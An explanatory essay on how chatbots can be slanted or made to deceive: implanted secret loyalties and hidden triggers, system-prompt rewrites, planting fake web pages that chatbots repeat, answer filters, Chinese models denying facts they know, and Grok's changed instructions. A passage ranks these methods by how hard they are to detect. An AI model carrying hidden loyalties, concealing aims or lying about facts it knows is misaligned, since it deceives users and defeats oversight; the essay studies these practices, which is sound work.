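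A fixed trigger phrase is not enough to create a secret loyalty, because the model would have to recognise for itself when its patron's interests are at stake, act to advance them, and hide this from anyone who asks. The post-training experiment demonstrates only a crude version, in which a phrase switches on one behaviour. An insider who controls post-training could go further than an outsider by training the model on examples of what the patron wants it to do in many situations. Implanted facts might also work. A model trained to believe that a certain general is the lawful head of state might help him without any concealed aim, because it would think it was obeying the law.

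### Rewriting the instructions

An operator can change a chatbot's behavior quickly by rewriting its system prompt instead of retraining the model. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, was changed this way.

Instructions have a shallower effect than training, though. To compare the two, Slocum and colleagues had an AI model write the 20 most convincing system prompts it could for each false fact, and kept the best one. The model given these prompts used most of the false facts in its tasks, but it often gave them up when challenged, and its internal activity differed from its activity for facts it had really learned. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to close this gap by training a model to accept whatever facts its prompt contains. This worked better than a prompt alone, but the model still gave way when someone kept arguing,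 and it held the facts less firmly than models each trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

A stubborn student who had some reason to suspect the ministry's version might argue the chatbot out of it. But the operator can withdraw the instruction after an election, before anyone has tested the chatbot properly.

### Supplying the pages it cites

A chatbot that searches the web can repeat a falsehood posted by someone outside the company that runs it. In February 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published a post on his own website ranking the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs, with himself first. The post cited the results of a South Dakota contest that he had made up, as he told Scientific American in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. It took him roughly 20 minutes, according to Digital Trends. CleanTechnica's *Hacking AI in Simple Ways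 to Spread Misinformation* (2026) reports that within a day ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the AI summaries above Google's search results were repeating the claim, but Anthropic's Claude was not.

Germain had chosen a subject on which no other page was likely to contradict him. The same is true of some local politics, though not of national politics. In September 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested how seven chatbots treat 12 political sites, six left-leaning and six right-leaning, that look like local newspapers. Of 168 answers to election questions, 48.2 per cent cited at least one such site, and only one answer described a cited site as partisan, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026). ChatGPT cited them most, in 70.8 per cent of its answers, and Grok least, in 29.2 per cent.

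Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3 per cent of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9 per cent. NewsGuard noted that the left-leaning networks had published much more often, which may explain the gap better than the chatbots' politics.

The overall rate doesn't apply to election questions in general. NewsGuard based its questions on subjects the 12 sites had recently covered, as the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網's *AI成政治宣傳新管道「粉紅肉渣」網站漸增* explains. The audit also measured what the chatbots cited, not whether voters believed them. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells a browser extension that displays its source ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. NewsGuard's own analysts wrote up the audit for Politico, which didn't replicate it.

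A separate investigation makes the finding more credible. NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) describes 37 sites apparently run by a single operator. One of them, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the same candidate for Congress. NPR asked ChatGPT and Gemini 37 questions, once each. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers and Gemini in none. When NPR asked about five Michigan city council candidates, ChatGPT cited the network every time.

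The articles usually linked to sources such as voting records and news reports, so much of their content may well have been true. The sites deceived readers by posing as newsrooms, and they slanted their coverage by leaving out most of what could be said for the other side. Someone had registered all but one of the sites within the same eight minutes, and ten still carried a leftover note about the kind of news they would publish once there was a way to find material, but NPR couldn't find out who ran them.

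Governments can benefit in a similar way. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) reports that when people asked AI systems questions in their national language and the answers cited outlets from their own country, state-controlled outlets appeared 1.65 times as often as commercial ones with the same share of web traffic. The study found no general preference for state media among the seven systems it tested.

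Flooding the web with propaganda seems to mislead chatbots less than one might expect. The pro-Kremlin Pravda network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 to spread 207 false claims, according to NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*. But in July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots on 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They failed less often than ordinary search results, though the AI summaries above search results failed more often.

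That looks like progress since NewsGuard's 2025 audit, which found false information in 35 per cent of answers on news topics, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). The comparison is rough, because NewsGuard's regular audits include prompts that imitate propagandists and the joint test did not. The joint test was also in English, and NewsGuard had already fact-checked all 15 stories, so each subject had received some coverage. A working paper that NPR cites found that AI tools make more mistakes when reliable sources are scarce and questionable ones are plentiful. Germain's single post succeeded under those conditions, which are common in city council elections.

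### Filtering the answer

The operator can also pass each answer through a separate program that can block or replace it. The model may have written that the soldiers fired first, but the student sees only a refusal. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* notes that Chinese regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content. A filter is one way to comply. If the developer has released the model, anyone can avoid the filter by running the model on their own computer.

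A filter is better at suppressing a subject than at making people believe an invented story. It can still mislead if it blocks answers about one party's crimes but not the other's. Refusals may also have innocent causes. Gemini declined to answer seven of NPR's election questions, and a voter can't tell whether a filter, the model's training or its instructions produced such a reply.

### Which methods are hardest to notice?

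An outsider who can question a chatbot freely, but can't see its training data, instructions or internal activity, will find it easier to notice a political slant than to explain it. During Hungary's 2026 election, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe gave ChatGPT a detailed profile of a voter whose views matched those of the opposition party Tisza. ChatGPT failed to recommend Tisza in 90 per cent of the tests, according to Digital Trends. The researchers found no evidence that anyone had arranged this, and possible causes included gaps in the training data, safety filters and Tisza's rapid rise after 2024. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* describes the same difficulty. A model's home region affects its training text, its languages and its moderation rules, and outsiders struggle to separate these effects.

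If the question is only whether she would notice that something was wrong, the order is probably as follows, with the hardest first:

1. **Hidden triggers and secret loyalties.** The model behaves normally unless the right condition arises, and she doesn't know what the condition is. She could ask thousands of questions without meeting it, so the search for hidden aims has to look beyond ordinary answers.
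2. **Choice of pre-training text.** There may be no single false sentence to catch, and rival chatbots that learned from the same web pages may share the tilt. It took Waight and colleagues a comparison across many languages to find one.
3. **Invented documents.** The model defends the falsehood with apparent conviction, and nothing distinguishes it from an ordinary error. But rival chatbots will probably give a different answer, and so will the judge's report if she can find it.
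4. **Post-training on preferred answers.** The tilt tends to spread to related subjects, which gives her more chances to see it, and the model may contradict itself when a task calls for what it learned in pre-training.
5. **The system prompt.** She can't see the instructions, but the model may abandon the false version if she argues. A sudden change in everyone's answers also attracts attention.
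6. **Web pages.** The chatbot usually names its sources, so she can open them. She will have more trouble finding out who owns them.
7. **Filters.** A refusal is visible to the person who receives it, and she can easily check whether it is selective.

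## Do Chinese models know the facts they deny?

China is the clearest case of intended political deception in widely used chatbots, because its government has published rules on what they may say. Those rules give companies a reason to make their models answer falsely about topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. But a model that learned from censored text might not know the true answer, in which case its false answer would not be a lie.

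### What the rules require

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on August 15, 2023, require companies to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and keep out content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Companies must also keep out false information and make their services more accurate. These duties can conflict, since a true account of a massacre may well harm the nation's image.

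A company whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. Regulators can ask it to explain where its training data came from. If the company finds the service producing illegal content, it must stop the output, retrain the model and report the matter. The law therefore covers the choice of training text, post-training and the filter on finished answers.

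Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu report in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that the regulator enforces this. The regulator recorded 238 registrations in 2024 and ran a campaign against misuse of AI from April to July 2025. According to its public reports, the company BaiChuan tightened its rules for collecting web pages during the campaign, and other companies got better at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic material.

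A national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), has since added numerical thresholds. Under the standard, in force since November 1, 2025, developers should reject any data source if more than 5 per cent of its content is illegal or "unhealthy", and keep a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords, updated weekly. They should also test the model on two sets of questions. The model should refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and at most 5 per cent of the second, which has to include questions about China's political system, its history and its heroic martyrs.

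So a developer can't pass by making the model refuse every question about Chinese politics. The model has to answer some of them in a way that inspectors will accept. The standard doesn't require falsehoods, but it probably makes slanted answers more attractive to developers than refusals. DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba Cloud, whose parent company makes the Qwen models, helped to draft it. The keyword and refusal targets appear in an appendix of reference methods. CSET, which published the English translation, doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable in such a competitive industry.

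### Telling a lie from ignorance

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, tested whether Chinese models have the facts they deny. They worked mainly with two models that anyone can download, Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. The questions covered 12 subjects, including the Tiananmen protests, the Uyghurs, Covid, Xi Jinping and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. The test had three stages:

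1. An OpenAI model wrote 960 questions, and Qwen3-32B answered each one five times. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers, using 10 to tune their methods and 90 for the test itself.
2. GPT-4.1-mini, another OpenAI model, answered each question 20 times. The researchers extracted the factual claims, kept those that appeared at least three times, and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash check them. This left over 1,500 reference facts.
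3. The Chinese models answered each question ten times. Gemini identified complete refusals and gave the other answers an honesty score from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness. It also recorded whether each answer mentioned, omitted or contradicted each reference fact.

The researchers later put the same questions to three much larger Chinese models.

| Model | Honesty score | Reference facts mentioned in an average answer | Answers that contradict at least one fact | Complete refusals |
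|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 42.8 | 44.9% | 36.6% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 17.2 | 14.1% | 45.4% | 17.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.3 | 14.8% | 37.6% | 16.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 26.9 | 24.5% | 43.9% | 19.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 27.1 | 25.4% | 43.8% | 19.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, for comparison | 94.0 | 82.0% | 3.9% | 0% |

All five Chinese models contradicted a fact much more often than they refused to answer. They also left out many of the reference facts, and DeepSeek-R1 mentioned only about one in seven.

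The models' inconsistent answers are the first sign that they know more than this. When asked about the Uyghurs, Qwen3 usually gave false answers but occasionally gave a true and detailed one. Qwen3-32B answered each question ten times, and for 69 per cent of the reference facts, more of its answers stated the fact than contradicted it. A model is unlikely to produce so many specific facts by chance.

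The models can also recognise many of their own false answers. The researchers showed each model its answers as if a different model had written them, and asked it to judge their accuracy. The score averaged the model's accuracy on truthful and untruthful answers, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Qwen3-32B scored 86.3 per cent, compared with 91.8 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini on the same answers. The smaller model scored 83.2 per cent, compared with 96.3 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini. The claim that censored models judge almost as well as uncensored ones therefore fits the larger model better.

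The smaller model did far worse when the researchers asked it directly whether its last response had been inaccurate or biased. It scored 34.4 per cent because it said yes more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones. Even in the good results, a model might have picked out untruthful answers by their official phrasing, without comparing them with anything it knows. The researchers also made the task easier by leaving out answers that were hard to classify.

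The third piece of evidence avoids these problems. Casademunt and colleagues trained the two Qwen3 models on general examples of honesty, such as admitting to an earlier deception, none of which concerned the censored subjects. Over ten answers to each question, the share of reference facts the smaller model recovered rose from 26.5 to 73.2 per cent, and the share it mostly contradicted fell from 43.8 to 20.2 per cent. For the larger model, the share recovered rose from 68.8 to 77.3 per cent. Since the training examples contained none of the missing facts, the models must have learned them earlier.

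It is less clear that the models became more honest. Training on ordinary chat examples also made their answers more truthful, so many kinds of further training may just weaken their tendency to suppress facts, although honesty fell when DeepSeek had written the answers in the chat examples. But why the models started to tell the truth doesn't matter for the question of what they know. The larger models seem to know the facts too, since one method that needed no retraining raised DeepSeek-R1's honesty score to 77, MiniMax-M2.5's to 75 and Qwen3.5-397B's to 51.

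Many of these false answers are therefore lies, but some may be errors. The smaller Qwen3 model still contradicted a fifth of the facts after its honesty training, and it may never have learned those facts.

The scores don't measure how often Chinese models mislead people in ordinary use. The researchers chose questions that Qwen3-32B did badly on, and their selection method counted a refusal as better than a falsehood, so the test will be full of questions that draw false answers. They say they could easily have chosen questions that the models always refuse to answer.

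The researchers also used an AI model to grade the answers and took the facts from a Western model, GPT-4.1-mini. That model's own score of 94 is partly circular, because the facts came from its answers. The Western source hardly matters for a fact such as the detention of the dissident Liu Xiaobo in 2008. It matters more for another item on the list, the claim that the lack of a transparent investigation deepened public suspicion after police used force in a Hong Kong metro station, because a model could dispute that without lying.

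### How Chinese models compare with others

Pan and Xu's comparison gives a better idea of how common censorship is, because they didn't choose questions that the models had already failed. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, generally 100 times each. They took the subjects from events the government had censored on social media, from Human Rights Watch reports and from Wikipedia pages China had blocked.

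When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. No American model refused more than 2.8 per cent of the time. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter on average, even excluding refusals, which is a rough sign that they left information out.

Chinese and American models differed less consistently in how often they made false statements. Pan and Xu called an answer completely inaccurate if it did not convey the key parts of the correct one. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with about 8 per cent of BaiChuan's and ChatGLM's, and 6 to 10 per cent for the American models they scored.

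This category includes more than false statements. Some answers disputed the question, as when a model replied that no official information showed Wei Jingsheng to be a democracy activist. Others left out the main point, as when a model described China's control of the internet without mentioning the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. Some answers made things up. One model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

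The invention about Liu is the most striking of these, but ignorance could also explain it most easily. Models often make up a career for a person they know little about, and censors have removed much of the Chinese-language writing about dissidents. Pan and Xu accept that this may explain some inaccurate answers, and they didn't test what the models knew.

The researchers tested whether Chinese training text could explain the whole difference. If it did, the Chinese models should have been much more open in English. They refused somewhat less often in English, but the gap between the two languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. On 30 less sensitive questions, the Chinese and American models also differed much less. Both results suggest that the companies deliberately restrict political answers, although the study can't prove that the law is the cause.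 ChatGLM, which refused least, came out before the 2023 rules took effect, but its academic origins might also explain its openness.

Three of the four Chinese models date from 2023, and Pan and Xu wrote their questions in June of that year, but a newer test suggests that the problem persists. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 current models on 50 well-founded claims critical of China, for instance that the army violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests. A model that is only cautious about politics should treat these claims like other political claims, and ten of the models roughly did. Censorship explained part of the low scores of two Chinese developers' models.

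Some Russian models show this pattern too. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) reports that the chatbots GigaChat and YandexGPT refuse many questions about political figures when people ask in Russian. It adds that a model may refuse some of these questions only because it lacks information about the person.

### What DeepSeek-R1 leaves out

DeepSeek-R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, so researchers can compare its reasoning with its answer. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found that it often skips the reasoning on censored subjects. They collected questions from Reddit, Twitter and an AI model, and removed any that at least one of three other models treated as harmful. They then kept about 10,030 that R1 censored.

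R1 openly refused only 2.7 per cent of these. It answered the other 97.3 per cent with stock responses favourable to China. When the researchers asked about the history behind Taiwan's independence movement, for instance, it replied that Taiwan had been an inalienable part of China since ancient times. This answer omits the history and makes a disputed claim instead, and the study doesn't count omissions and false statements separately. R1 had censored every one of these questions, so the percentages show how it censors but not how often.

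The researchers then wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects. For 66 of the subjects, R1 censored every question. It was most open about the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous economic campaign, but still censored two-thirds of the questions on it.

Ignorance alone probably doesn't explain R1's answers on these subjects. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model that contributed to R1's training, censored only 13 per cent of the 10,030 questions. V3 could discuss most of the subjects, though the researchers didn't check whether all its uncensored answers were accurate.

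Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) detect omission more directly in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, by comparing R1's reasoning with its answers. They asked R1, in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics from articles that Chinese censors had removed. It returned an error or a blank for 12 of them (1.9 per cent). For another 72 (11.1 per cent), the reasoning mentioned the topic but the answer contained none of its key words. Neither happened with 20 unrelated topics. In those 72 cases R1 began to address the subject and then dropped it, though counting key words can't show whether the answer was false.

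Qiu and colleagues also looked for propaganda, but their results are less convincing. They gave R1's reasoning to V3 and treated V3's text as the answer R1 would have given without interference. R1's real answers used words such as "transparency" and "fact" less often than V3's text did, and "innovation" and "enhance" more often. The last two are frequent in the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, but they are also common words in general. V3 may also have reviewed the reasoning instead of answering from it, which would explain why its text so often contained the word for "review".

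Refusal rates for DeepSeek differ so much between studies partly because researchers count refusals differently. Pan and Xu counted short apologies, whereas Qiu and colleagues counted only errors and blanks. If R1 reasoned about a topic and then apologised in one line, Pan and Xu would record a refusal, while Qiu and colleagues would probably record an omission. An audit that counted only refusals would also miss answers that fail to comply without openly refusing. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports that these made up 23 per cent of Chinese-language answers to political requests, compared with 2 per cent in English.

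### Users outside China

The Chinese central government's rules cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, but a company that releases a censored model for download also exports the censorship. Naseh and colleagues report that R1's censorship persists when people run the model on their own computers, where no Chinese company can filter the answers. Foreign companies may build products on such models without knowing what the models suppress. Pan and Xu mention concerns about GeoGPT, a chatbot for geologists based on Alibaba's Qwen.

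Asking in another language does not reliably avoid the problem. When Naseh and colleagues translated their English questions, R1 censored 99.6 per cent of them in Chinese, 81 per cent in Korean and 61 per cent in Farsi. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on Taiwan's sovereignty, and all six Chinese models failed. Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0 out of 10 in both Chinese and English. These Taiwan results are weaker evidence of lying than the results on Tiananmen, because the dispute over Taiwan is partly about what should count as a country.

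Chinese speakers abroad may be the most exposed to this censorship. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that six of eight models that answered factually in English refused or steered the answer when asked the same questions in Chinese. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found signs of censorship in every model it tested, and warns that manipulation aimed at people in China also reaches the diaspora. Western models can pick up some of the bias from Chinese state media in their training text, though Fortune (2026) notes that research hasn't shown that Beijing deliberately manipulated the models of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta.

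Censorship can also pass from one model to another. Developers often train a smaller model on a larger one's answers, a process called distillation. Naseh and colleagues added 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples for a small Qwen model. The Qwen model then censored 95.5 per cent of new questions about Taiwan, and some on other Chinese subjects, while its mathematics and science scores barely fell. But the six smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 censored at most 0.3 per cent of the original questions. A model seems to inherit the censorship only if its training examples include enough censored answers.

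None of these studies measured what users came to believe. Pan and Xu expect the effect to depend on who is asking. People who already know about Tiananmen may ask mainly to test the chatbot, and they learn little from a refusal. People who want basic information are more likely to miss out, and they may not realise that politics is the reason. For example, DeepSeek refused to give the researchers travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao.

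## Have American chatbots been slanted on purpose?

Chinese companies censor their chatbots to comply with published rules. American companies face no comparable rules, although President Trump has signed an order saying that AI models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Evidence that an American company slanted its chatbot on purpose therefore has to come from the company's staff, the chatbot's instructions or the pattern of its answers.

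The best-documented case is Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI launched in November 2023. Musk had told Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that training AI to be "woke" meant training it to lie, and that this was deadly. But when the researcher David Rozado gave Grok a political quiz soon after the launch, its answers put it on the libertarian left, slightly further than ChatGPT. Musk promised "immediate action" to bring Grok closer to neutral.

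### Grok's changing instructions

In February 2025, days after xAI released Grok 3, users of Musk's social network X found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore all sources that say Musk or Trump spreads misinformation. Anyone who asked Grok who spreads misinformation would have received an answer that left out the evidence about both men, with no sign that anything was missing, though the instruction didn't require Grok to say anything false.

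Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee who had come from OpenAI added the line without asking anyone, and that Musk was not involved (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI removed it after users complained, within about a week of Grok 3's release. When Nolan questioned Grok after the removal, its answer was that Musk does amplify disinformation. Babuschkin said the system was working as it should, because anyone could read the prompt. Users did catch the line quickly, but one employee had been able to change the answers everyone received.

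In May 2025 Grok began replying to unrelated questions on X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory that the country's white people are being deliberately exterminated. A month earlier it had written that no trustworthy sources supported Musk's claim on the subject, but now it told journalists at The Guardian that its creators had instructed it to treat the genocide as real. A chatbot's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but xAI confirmed that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt.

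xAI fixed the problem within hours and began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Its explanation left open who had made the change and why. Days later Grok expressed doubt about how many Jews the Nazis had killed, and blamed the same change. It then claimed that xAI had corrected the error, while still writing, falsely, that academics dispute the total.

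Users noticed the May change quickly because it affected answers on all kinds of topics. A better-written instruction that applied only to questions about South Africa might have lasted much longer.

Musk had publicly called for the changes made to Grok in July 2025. In June he criticised Grok for "parroting legacy media", and on July 4 he announced that xAI had improved it significantly. In the published system prompt, xAI now instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. On July 8 Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and removed the line about politically incorrect claims. It blamed a code update, which it said had restored older instructions, including one to mirror the tone of X users, and had exposed Grok to extremist posts.

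The outburst ended within a day, but Grok's shift to the right lasted. According to The New York Times, xAI told Grok on July 11 not to trust the mainstream media blindly, and on July 15 it restored the line about political incorrectness. The newspaper compared thousands of Grok's answers and found that they had become more conservative on many issues, in several cases shortly after Musk had objected to an answer. For example, when asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok said before the July changes that it couldn't tell without more data, and afterward said it was the left.

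Musk slanted Grok on purpose, but he didn't necessarily intend to deceive anyone. He presents the changes as correcting a bias that Grok picked up from the media. If he believes that, he may have made Grok's answers less accurate while thinking he was making them more accurate. To be deceiving people, he would have to be pursuing something other than the truth, and his instructions alone don't show that he was.

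Within a week of Grok 4's release on July 9, users noticed that it often searched X for Musk's opinions before answering questions about abortion or the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. In one case, its displayed reasoning cited Musk's influence as a justification. An instruction could have caused this, but a model that has learned who owns it might also infer that the owner's opinion matters, without anyone intending it.

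On November 20, 2025, three days after xAI released Grok 4.1, users reported that it was praising Musk extravagantly. It ranked him with Isaac Newton for intelligence and above LeBron James for overall fitness. The next day, many of the answers disappeared from X, and Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning that users had phrased their questions to provoke such praise.

Some users did ask Grok to praise Musk once the joke had spread, and it told them that he would have risen from the dead faster than Jesus. But the first reports were of unprompted praise. Early reviewers had also found Grok 4.1 unusually sycophantic, though that fault would normally lead a model to flatter the user, not the company's owner. It's plausible that someone had trained or instructed Grok to favour Musk, but the answers don't prove it.

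### An encyclopedia written by Grok

At a conference in September 2025, Musk and David Sacks discussed how Grok learned from Wikipedia and other sources. Sacks complained that Wikipedia was biased and suggested publishing Grok's knowledge as "Grokipedia". About two months later, Sacks gave the interview in which he called AI that rewrites history the technology's biggest risk.

Grokipedia opened on October 27, 2025, with more than 800,000 articles. Musk said his team had told Grok to take Wikipedia's top million articles and change their content. Many stayed almost identical to Wikipedia's. Where they differed, the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact found unsourced and misleading claims. For example, the article on the Canadian singer Feist said her father died in 2021 and cited an article from 2017. That looks like an ordinary error, but other changes have a clear political direction.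 The Atlantic's Matteo Wong found that Grokipedia describes "white genocide" as happening now. Five months earlier, xAI had attributed the same claim to an unauthorised change.

Readers can only suggest changes to the articles, and Grok accepts or rejects them. By early 2026, Grok itself was making more than three-quarters of the suggestions, according to the Tow Center for Digital Journalism. Updates stopped in spring 2026 and resumed in September.

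Few people seem to have read Grokipedia at first. Daily visits from the United States fell from a peak of 460,000 the day after the launch to about 35,000 two weeks later. But The Guardian reported in January 2026 that GPT-5.2, one of the models behind ChatGPT, frequently cited it, and The Verge found that chatbots from Google, Microsoft and Perplexity used it for obscure questions. This weakens the protection that competition between chatbots offers, because a student who doubted Grok and asked ChatGPT instead might still get Grok's version.

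### Do the other chatbots lean left?

Conservatives accuse the other American chatbots of the opposite slant. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, tested six models for The Washington Post, which has a content partnership with OpenAI. The models gave answers of no more than 30 words to more than two dozen questions on subjects such as the death penalty, taxes on the wealthy and the electoral college. Schaul marked by hand whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The shares below come from Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, and the model versions come from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

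| Model | Only left-leaning | Only right-leaning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 0% | 93% |

The Post also asked each question five times and found that the shares stayed fairly stable. An OpenAI model sorted those repeated answers, and its sorting matched the reporter's in 98 per cent of cases.

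OpenAI and Google said they couldn't reproduce the one-sided answers, and Anthropic said that Claude normally has more space for context. The 30-word limit makes it harder to mention both sides, but Gemini mentioned both in 93 per cent of its answers. A stronger objection is that the Post used the interface meant for programmers, with its own system prompt, so people who use the ordinary apps may see different answers.

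Grok's answer on trans rights was entirely right-leaning and matched Musk's public position. The Decoder takes this as a sign that someone intervened on that subject. That is possible, but a third of Grok's answers were entirely right-leaning, so one match with his opinion is weak evidence.

The Post took its questions from a 2025 study by Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer of Stanford and Sean Westwood of Dartmouth. The researchers asked more than 10,000 Americans to rate the slant of answers that 24 models from eight companies gave to 30 political questions. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that, for 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats saw one in those of seven, so Republican suspicion can't explain the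 result. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's. When the researchers told models to take a neutral stance, people found the answers less biased and trusted them more.

Both tests mostly asked about values, so they can reveal slant but not factual errors. A model can be biased without being misinformed, as Jim Agresti, president of the research organisation Just Facts, told Fox News, according to Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude i Grok przyłapane na zmyślaniu. Badacze alarmują*.

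In August 2026 Just Facts published a test of whether chatbots also get political facts wrong. *Artificial Ignorance* (Issues & Insights, 2026), Just Facts' own account of the test, describes 100 multiple-choice questions, each designed to draw out a falsehood popular on one political side. One asked whether the United States spends more per school pupil than any other nation, as Trump has claimed; the country ranked fifth of 36 developed countries in 2020. Another asked whether government funding per college student has fallen since 2000, as Senators Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders have claimed; it has risen by 31 per cent after inflation.

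| Chatbot | Correct on falsehoods from the right | Correct on falsehoods from the left | Cited sources that existed and supported the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 94% | 75% | 57% |
| Gemini | 91% | 76% | 49% |
| Claude | 91% | 81% | 44% |
| Grok | 73% | 84% | 32% |

Only ChatGPT's gap was statistically significant. The percentages imply that 67 questions concerned falsehoods from the left and 33 falsehoods from the right, so Grok's 73 per cent reflects just nine wrong answers.

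Just Facts set its method before the test and published the questions and replies, so others can check its work. But it wrote the questions, taking many from its own website, and decided which answers were correct. Its judgement matters most on disputed subjects. In a follow-up exchange about Covid vaccines, Claude wrote that the trials had found slightly more deaths among vaccinated people, but that overwhelming real-world evidence had since reversed that finding. Just Facts called this a falsehood from the left, though most medical authorities would probably agree with Claude.

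### Why the tests disagree

Grok's political slant looks different in every test. Americans in the 2025 study saw xAI's models as the second most left-leaning. A year later, the Post still found that Grok gave more left-leaning than right-leaning answers, while its errors in the Just Facts test tended to the right. The tests measure different things, but some of the variation may also reflect changes to Grok. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that only Grok had shifted notably as politics in Washington changed.

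Mediaite describes Grok and Gemini as by far the most balanced models in the Post's test. Gemini usually gave both sides in the same answer. Grok took one side in 73 per cent of its answers, but those answers were split fairly evenly between left and right. A voter who asks Grok only about the death penalty can therefore get a one-sided answer, even though its answers look balanced on average.

Measurements of slant also depend on who or what scores the answers. The company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots and had its own AI model grade the answers, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. Biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's mostly leaned right. But AI models can be poor judges of political slant. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large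 Language Models*, found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2 per cent of far-left content but only 2 per cent of far-right content. A grader with those faults would find a left-leaning slant in neutral answers.

The companies use their own measures. OpenAI says it works to measure and reduce political bias. Anthropic says it tests every model before launch, and that Claude should treat opposing viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. Claude could meet that standard and still do badly on the Post's if it wrote equally good essays for and against the death penalty but argued for abolition when asked for its answer in 30 words. Campbell Brown, who runs Forum AI, objects that the companies are "essentially grading their own homework". Outside tests reduce that problem, but her company's results also depend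 on a grader it built.

People also disagree about whether every question deserves a neutral answer. When the Post asked whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources, Gemini gave arguments on both sides, and no other model made a case for conquest. Gemini's answer would score well on a measure of balance, but many people would think worse of Gemini for it. Hall concedes that an answer people see as neutral may not be factually correct. If a chatbot in the port city gave equal space to the judge's finding and the party's denial, readers might find that fair, although only one of the accounts is true.

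### A tilt without a designer

Companies with very different politics have ended up with left-leaning chatbots, so the slant is probably not the work of a few activists at OpenAI. One of these companies is DeepSeek, which operates under Chinese censorship. Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built its chatbot Arya with "Christian values and conservative principles", yet half of Arya's answers to the Post were entirely left-leaning. Musk wanted Grok to lean right and still hasn't fully succeeded.

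Shared training text would explain much of this. Developers also copy one another. Musk has admitted that xAI trained Grok partly on the output of OpenAI's models. The people who rate chatbots' answers during training may add to the tilt.

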